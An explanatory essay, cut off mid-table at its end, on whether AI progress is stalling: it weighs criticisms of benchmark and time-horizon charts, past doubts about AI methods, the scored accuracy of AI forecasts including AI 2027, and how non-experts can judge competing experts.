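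The calculation does support the narrower point that buying more computing power for training is a poor way to gain the last few points on this test. Shukla himself expects progress to continue through longer reasoning, better designs and improved later training. The record on Epoch AI's index was about 155 when his paper came out, and it rose by more than seven points in the following six months.

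### Naam's comparison with real work

The strongest recent criticism of capability charts is that benchmark scores are rising fast but don't describe real work. Ramez Naam, whose earlier argument about research getting harder was about the pace of future discoveries, made this criticism in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies.

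He takes a model's score on the Capabilities Index and converts it into the time horizon that METR's trend would predict. Then he compares this prediction with how the same company's AI does on its employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. (For the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, the gaps are 111-fold and 114-fold.)

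Naam also estimates that the best AI on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes and Google's at about nine. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer comparisons because they match each company's data to an estimate for the same model.

He adds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. He doesn't blame METR, which he says understands the problem and is working on it. But he calls Anthropic's failure to publish comparable data irresponsible.

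#### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November report that Naam uses, openly describes where coding agents speed up research and where they still struggle. According to Udinmwen's TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers still ran up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day, so they evidently find agents worth using.

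In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a horizon of 12 minutes, because the announcement describes the hardest tasks that agents sometimes manage, while the horizon is the task length at which they succeed four times out of five.

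The 46% helps show what kind of gap Naam has found. Putting it and the 12 minutes into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, some eleven times the 80% horizon. Success at OpenAI therefore falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so agents must be failing many short tasks for reasons other than length. The difference between 79% on one kind of work and 25% on another also suggests this.

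#### Three objections

Naam's addendum responds to three objections: that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The index is a loose guide to time horizons, as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 show. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or at least 20 index points, and a model's score is uncertain by only about three points either way. A bigger weakness is that the conversion extends METR's trend beyond the range of METR's tasks. The 26.7 hours is a projection, and METR doesn't trust even its direct measurements above 16 hours.

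The objection about Anthropic has some merit. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. With k at 0.86, METR's formula would convert that to a horizon about three times as long, which is far from enough to close a 33-fold gap.

Impossible tasks could matter much more. An employee may ask an agent for something that can't be done, or that it can't do without a password or a file it doesn't have. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on feasible tasks. If some of its tasks are impossible whatever their length, its measured horizons shrink:

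| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 18% | 6.0 hours | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

If 18% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of more than 14, even though the model is as able as before. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share of impossible tasks. But the example shows that an 80% horizon is a fragile measure for messy work, and that Naam's case would be stronger if it relied on the 50% horizon.

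The two sides may also measure people's working time differently. METR times people who have never seen the project, and says they probably take longer than professionals who do equivalent work every day. OpenAI presumably counts the hours of researchers who know the company's code. If familiarity made people four times as fast, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about eightfold.

None of this shows that a model with a 20-hour horizon can do 20 hours of an employee's work, and METR has always warned against reading its chart that way. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than most real jobs, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work rather than only whether it passes automatic tests. Naam's figure for the gap between a model's horizon and the real work it can do is larger than many readers of the chart would have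 guessed.

#### A lower level or a slower trend?

A gap in level does not by itself show how fast progress is. If real work always trailed the chart by a factor of 33, and the horizon doubled every four months, companies would reach each point on the chart about 20 months late but would progress just as fast.

Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters most for judging whether progress is slowing. It covers only about four months, and the tasks may have changed in that time. People hand over harder work as their tools improve, and OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. If each month's three-hour tasks are harder than the last, success rates can stay flat while the agents get better. OpenAI could settle the matter by saving a few hundred real tasks from June, with their files and instructions, and giving them to each new model.

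### Checkable and open-ended work

The gap may have a deeper cause. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the tasks that suit reinforcement learning best. So the charts measure the kind of work that developers train models on. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, but they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

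METR's November update provides some evidence. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised and that much more work was needed.

Yet models have improved at open-ended work. METR judged that models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and that newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". That is a noticeable improvement for one year, even if the results aren't yet useful. It can't be converted into a doubling time because the judgements have no unit, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The gap between checkable and open-ended work could be growing simply because models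 are improving faster at checkable work.

These patterns help to distinguish a slower trend from a chart that measures the wrong thing:

| What an outsider sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| One test levels off near its maximum while harder tests keep rising | The test is saturated |
| Growth falls on several tests that all have room left | Progress is slowing |
| Real work trails a benchmark by a constant factor | The benchmark overstates ability but gets the pace right |
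| Checkable tasks improve while open-ended work barely changes | The chart covers too narrow a range of work |

The first pattern is common, and it explains Shukla's wall. The second does not appear in METR's or Epoch AI's data up to mid-2026. Distinguishing between the last two will take a year or two of results from the same open-ended tasks, preferably with judges who don't know which model or person did the work.

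Even a good measure of open-ended tasks might not capture what people care about. In a comment on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress are all different things. He says many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code but release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. If he is right, time horizons could keep doubling for years while the output of companies and laboratories grew much more slowly. A chart of AI's abilities wouldn't show that slowdown in what AI does for people.

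## Comparing the doubt with earlier predictions and their outcomes

People have doubted AI's methods since the 1960s, so an outsider can compare a new doubt with many old ones. The early doubters made famous arguments but gave no probabilities. More recently, researchers have collected many dated, numerical forecasts, many of which can now be scored against what happened. For the early cases, it helps to ask separately whether the doubter was right about the method and what then happened to the field.

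### One-layer networks

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple patterns. It multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results and switched on if the total was above a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights can't do some very simple tasks.

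The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the inputs are x and y, the weights v and w, and the threshold t, the network switches on when vx + wy > t. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

| x | y | Should it switch on? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | v > t |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w > t |
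| 1 | 1 | No | v + w ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives v + w > 2t. Because t can't be negative, 2t is at least t, so v + w must be greater than t. The last row requires the opposite, so no weights meet all four conditions, and more training or a faster computer wouldn't help.

Two layers are enough. In the first layer, one unit switches on when x + y > 0.5, meaning at least one input is on, and another switches on when x + y > 1.5, meaning both are. The second layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and switches on if the result is above 0.5. The result is 1 − 0 = 1 if only one input is on and 1 − 1 = 0 if both are.

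Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote that in their intuitive judgement the extension to several layers was "sterile", though they thought the question worth studying. That judgement was wrong, although their theorem was correct. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each parameter, in any layer, would change the error. Developers still use it to train models. Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 17 years between the book and 1986, although slow computers and competition for money probably contributed as much as the book did. During that time, most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules.

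### Search and hand-written rules

In 1973 the British Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that AI had fallen far short of its promises. The main technical reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying every sequence of actions has to examine b^d sequences, where b is the number of actions available at each step and d is the number of steps. With ten actions, five steps give 100,000 sequences and 20 steps give 10^20, which would take about 3,200 years to search at a billion sequences a second.

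Lighthill was right that faster computers alone wouldn't turn programs that solved toy problems into programs that solved real ones. Britain stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities, and large-scale support returned only in 1983. But the combinatorial explosion is a fundamental obstacle only to blind search, and search became powerful once programs could identify which branches to ignore. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using largely hand-made rules for evaluating positions. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players using neural networks that had learned to evaluate positions.

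Funding returned in the 1980s and went largely to expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. One of them, XCON, selected parts for computers at Digital Equipment Corporation and by some estimates saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies rushed to build their own. At a conference in 1984, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank warned that enthusiasm had far outrun the technology and that a collapse would follow. In 1987, the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national effort to build reasoning machines, ended in 1992 without achieving its main aims.

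People had to write every rule in a rule-based system, and specialists couldn't put much of what they knew into words. The system could also fail badly when a case fell outside its rules, and each new rule might conflict with old ones. More work of the same kind didn't solve these problems. This is the clearest early example of a fundamental obstacle in a method that companies had already spent heavily on. Researchers succeeded instead by letting programs learn from data. By 1997 shoppers could buy dictation software that worked this way, and in 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet photo-labeling contest by a wide margin.

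### The walls of 2018 and 2024

Six years after that victory, the physicist Mark Buchanan reported doubts about neural networks in the Bloomberg View article *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall*. François Chollet had written that research progress had been slowing for several years, and Gary Marcus had listed the reasons: each system did one narrow job, needed a huge amount of well-organised data, and couldn't use background knowledge to distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary". Buchanan concluded that AI probably wouldn't soon converse in a recognisably human way.

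This was a fair description of the systems of the time, but researchers were already developing their replacements. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and in June 2018 OpenAI presented its first GPT model, which learned from ordinary, unlabelled text. Less than five years after Buchanan's column, millions of people were conversing with ChatGPT. Unreliability, another of Marcus's complaints, is still a problem.

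Doubts arose again in November 2024, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. In Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*, Nick Potkalitsky, who writes about AI in education, took this as a sign that scaling was reaching its limits. He attributed the gains of the reasoning model o1 to "optimization rather than fundamental advances".

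OpenAI's later figures largely support him on pretraining. Orion was released as GPT-4.5, and apart from that model, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved until February 2026. But he was wrong about reasoning models. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, typically take specialists hours or days. The previous record was 2%.

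### How long the field took to recover

| Target of the doubt | Was the doubt right about the method? | What brought progress back | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer networks, 1969 | Yes | A way to train several layers | 17 years for neural networks |
| Search, 1973 | Yes, if the search is blind | Expert systems, then better judgement of which branches to search | 7 years |
| Expert systems, 1984 | Yes | Learning from data | 10 to 25 years after the collapse |
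| Deep learning, 2018 | Partly | Pretraining on unlabelled text | 2 years or less |
| Pretraining, 2024 | Largely, for about 15 months | Reasoning models | None |

All five doubts were about real weaknesses, but none of these weaknesses stopped AI for good. Researchers gave up one-layer networks and hand-written rules as main routes to AI, and repaired or added to the other three methods. The delays to AI progress shrank over time, from decades to none.

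One likely reason is that the field is now so large that people are working on many alternatives at once. The transformer existed before the 2018 column, and o1 before the reports about Orion. A less reassuring reason is that after 2018 and 2024 researchers could build on existing deep learning, whereas in the older cases they had to start again with a different method. The older cases are therefore the better guide to what would happen if pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools all stopped producing gains together.

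Five famous cases are not a fair sample. People retell them partly because AI recovered, and predictions that turned out wrong are entertaining. Technologies can also stall for years when money runs short. Supersonic passenger flight ended in 2003, mainly because it cost too much, and airlines have not brought it back.

Recent doubts can be right when written and wrong a year later. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew the claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) because AI agents held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition. He thinks the claim was probably true when he made it.

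### How to score a forecast

Because the early doubters gave no probabilities, nobody can calculate how wrong they were. For a forecast that does state one, the usual measure is squared error, also called the Brier score:

cost = (p − outcome)²

A forecast's score here is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did win gold, so the forecast scored (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95. If AI had failed, the forecast would have scored 0.0005.

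This rule makes it pay to be honest. If the real chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the average cost is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can avoid the first part, which comes from chance. The second part is zero only when p equals q, so a forecast that is too high or too low worsens the expected score.

The result of one question is weak evidence, though. An event with a real chance of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times, so a penalty of 0.95 could be bad luck. Luck matters less over many questions, provided that their outcomes don't all depend on the same thing.

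### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

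By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of them were about AI's test scores, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened. The costs below treat each one as a yes-or-no question:

| Test | Superforecasters | Cost | Experts in the field | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school contest problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
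| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

On these four questions, both groups did much worse than someone who said 50% every time. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so being wrong about that lowered a forecaster's score on every question.

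The superforecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. Their median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high. Over all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, and individuals in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Both assumptions were helped by the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend.

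Superforecasters made the same kind of mistake in an earlier contest. In mid-2021 they expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% by June 2022, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The result was 50%, according to Planned Obsolescence. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who organised the contest, had expected even slower progress. He did much better the following year, when the scores on MATH and MMLU fell near the middle of his forecast range. Forecasters can evidently learn from such a mistake, at least when they forecast only a year ahead.

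The tournament provides much weaker evidence about AGI. Superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", a system that passes a long Turing test and three other tests, was 2060, while the median for the nine AI experts who answered was 2046. Scores on the short-term questions were unrelated to people's views of long-term risks, so they don't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Forecasts also depended heavily on how the question was worded. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey soon afterwards, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to replace human labour completely.

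### What AI researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 and reported, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. In a larger survey in 2023, the median was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The predicted date hardly moved in ten years, so the expected wait became about ten years shorter. The popular joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away therefore doesn't fit these researchers' predictions.

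The date from the 2023 survey depended heavily on wording, however. The median answer was 2047 when the organisers asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when they asked about every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

That survey is one of a series that Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred, and slower progress in language, including programming.

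In the latest survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. This error is the opposite of the one people often expect from such surveys, which they suspect of attracting enthusiasts.

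#### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed a single panel repeatedly since mid-2025. This Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, company staff and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, at the start, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

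The squared error for 60% is only 0.16, which looks good but doesn't reflect how early the event came. A forecaster who expected the solution in 2039 and one who expected it in 2027 could both have said 60%. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and is on the panel, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. His squared error was 0.86, and he calls the estimate "woefully off".

Progress in programming was also surprising. The median expert expected the best score on a hard set of programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one recent set soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

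In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would have by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

In the same survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median year for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not the 50% that people may infer from the median. Under the survey's strict definition, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

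The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge an outcome, but at first worded the results as if the answers were ordinary probabilities. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters have done much better. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI compared the medians with the results:

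| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
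| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in programming and public concern, underestimated revenue by almost half, and were nearly exact on FrontierMath. They had some luck with the timing, because the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and many people answered after OpenAI had announced o3 (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was already too low by the start of 2025.

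The respondents were also unusual, since most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Respondents who expected this to happen later answered the 2025 questions about as accurately as the others. Like the tournament, the survey suggests that an outsider can learn little from one year's accuracy about who will be right over 20 years.

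Forecasts for 2026 were again mostly too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which made him more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

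In October, Todd reviewed 18 months of such predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and things they promised in six months typically took six to 18. Todd attributes his own errors mainly to the faster trend that began in 2024. He hadn't known whether it would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between what the old and new paces implied.

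His explanation also limits what the review can show. If most of the misses had the same cause, they count as one large surprise rather than a dozen separate ones, and forecasters could overestimate progress next time. They also did not underestimate everything. Most expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

### When optimists were wrong

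Optimists have a poor record too, and it goes back further. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems of logic, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within 20 years, and 61 years later they still aren't. Minsky saw the weakness of perceptrons but was no better at judging the approach he preferred. In 1970 a magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

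These predictions appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned online list that is useful for finding examples. It can't show how often optimists are wrong, because it leaves out predictions that came true.

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong in a different way. AI has become good at finding many kinds of abnormality in scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists and often can't find enough of them. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Even a correct forecast about an AI's ability can therefore lead to a wrong forecast about a job.

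Optimists about self-driving cars underestimated how reliable the cars would have to be. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Google's sister company Waymo did open a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a million miles without one is weak evidence that a car is safe. Engineers spent years on rare situations that the early demonstrations had not included. The cars eventually arrived in a limited number of places, so the obstacle was not fundamental, but an investor who needed them by 2017 would still have lost money.

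Recent predictions by prominent people look poor when held strictly to their deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, another unsigned website, had settled five forecasts by September, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human, a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year.

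Todd judges company leaders much less harshly than the website does because he considers how late a prediction was, while the website counts only whether it met its deadline. Amodei's forecast missed its deadline, but by late 2026 many software teams were letting AI write nearly all their code. Simon's forecast about human work also missed, by more than 40 years so far. Both delays matter to anyone planning for next year, but only a long one like Simon's casts doubt on the method.

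### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Many readers thought its timeline was absurdly fast. The story included enough numerical predictions to grade, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

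They estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the story. For example, the story had a leading AI company reaching a value of $500 billion two months after publication, but OpenAI took about six months, a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, but the story had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the prediction, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 65%, something the story placed a year after publication would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

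Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the overall figure depends on how one combines the measures. One alternative they tried in February gave an average of 75%. The time horizon was either on pace or at two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on whether one corrects an error in the graph they originally published. Even the lowest of these results is impressive for a scenario they considered fast. But its most extraordinary part, in which AI research accelerates on its own, is set in 2027 and is still untested.

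### The revisions of November 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had become more cautious after publishing *AI 2027*. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Their dates then began to move closer. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had barely changed.

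Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

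The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. If METR is right, that forecast has a squared error of at least 0.92, although it was made only three months ahead by people with one of the better records in the field.

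Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's finding gives a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these calculations rely on data from Anthropic, and METR would not be surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the August forecast was reasonable and the November one was an overreaction. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that their modelling may contain errors.

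*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier, from 2031 to about 2028. Such changes aren't independent confirmation if the forecasters are reacting to the same report. The *AI 2027* group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, so its next revision could go either way.

### Skill at predicting politics

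The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the forecasters' record is less useful for judging that assumption. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations by trusting straight-line trends on logarithmic charts, and that politics, the economy and culture have no such trends.

Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. He also predicted a big surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, which didn't happen as he described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but it wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI companies together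 in one national project by mid-2026. Those companies still compete.

This evidence is thin because it consists of a few predictions, most of them by one person. Still, the difference matters for some doubts. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, an accident could turn voters against AI, and the United States and China could agree on limits. Someone who expects AI to stall for one of these reasons is making a political forecast, and the failure of so many technical doubts is weak evidence about whether that forecast is right.

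## Telling informed doubters from uninformed ones

Most people who hear that AI is about to stall will never check a proof or run a test, so they have to decide whom to believe. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001). In his version, a novice hears two people who claim to be experts contradict each other. She doesn't trust her own opinion on the subject enough to choose between them, and she has no time to become an expert.

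Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that her trust must then be blind. Goldman thought she could do better, and discussed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each side offers
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' ratings of the two, including credentials such as degrees
- interests and biases
- track records

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) proposed criteria for judging experts that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web should be able to apply. A trustworthy expert knows the field, reports honestly and answers criticism. Anderson applied the criteria to climate change, where they work well because specialists overwhelmingly agree. Specialists don't overwhelmingly agree about the future of AI, so the criteria give a less certain answer there.

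### Judging an argument from outside

Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only specialists can assess, from exoteric ones, which anyone can. For example, only a specialist can judge whether further training would make a large network forget its old skills, but anyone can type in a certain puzzle and see whether a chatbot solves it.

A novice who can't follow the arguments can still watch how each side treats the other's objections. If one person keeps producing rebuttals and the other never does, the first probably knows more. In the dispute over Apple's puzzle paper, though, even a novice could see that both sides were listening, because the Apple team dropped the unsolvable puzzles that Lawsen had pointed out and Lawsen conceded a point about token limits.

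Anderson calls the opposite behaviour dialogic irrationality. In her example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils, hears about a series of them leading to the whale, and repeats the claim. A doubter does much the same by quoting planning scores from before reasoning models after others have pointed out the newer results. So does an enthusiast who renews a forecast every year without mentioning the last deadline.

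Anderson notes that an answer can have the right form and still be false. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a faint sign of mastery, but warns that well-coached witnesses can fake them. That sign is now almost useless in writing, since anyone can ask a chatbot for a fluent rebuttal, and Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's rebuttal. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification".

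### When agreement adds nothing

It seems obvious that five experts should persuade a novice more than one. Goldman showed with a little probability theory that they may not. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both predict a wall. The novice should multiply her odds that a wall is coming by

[P(X | wall) / P(X | no wall)] × [P(Y | X, wall) / P(Y | X, no wall)]

P(X | wall) is the chance that X would predict a wall if one were coming. P(Y | X, wall) is the chance that Y would also predict a wall if one were coming and X had predicted it. If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. The bracket also equals 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as she is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong.

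Suppose each expert is twice as likely to predict a wall when one is coming as when it isn't, and the novice starts from even odds:

| Who predicts a wall | Odds of a wall | Probability |
|---|---|---|
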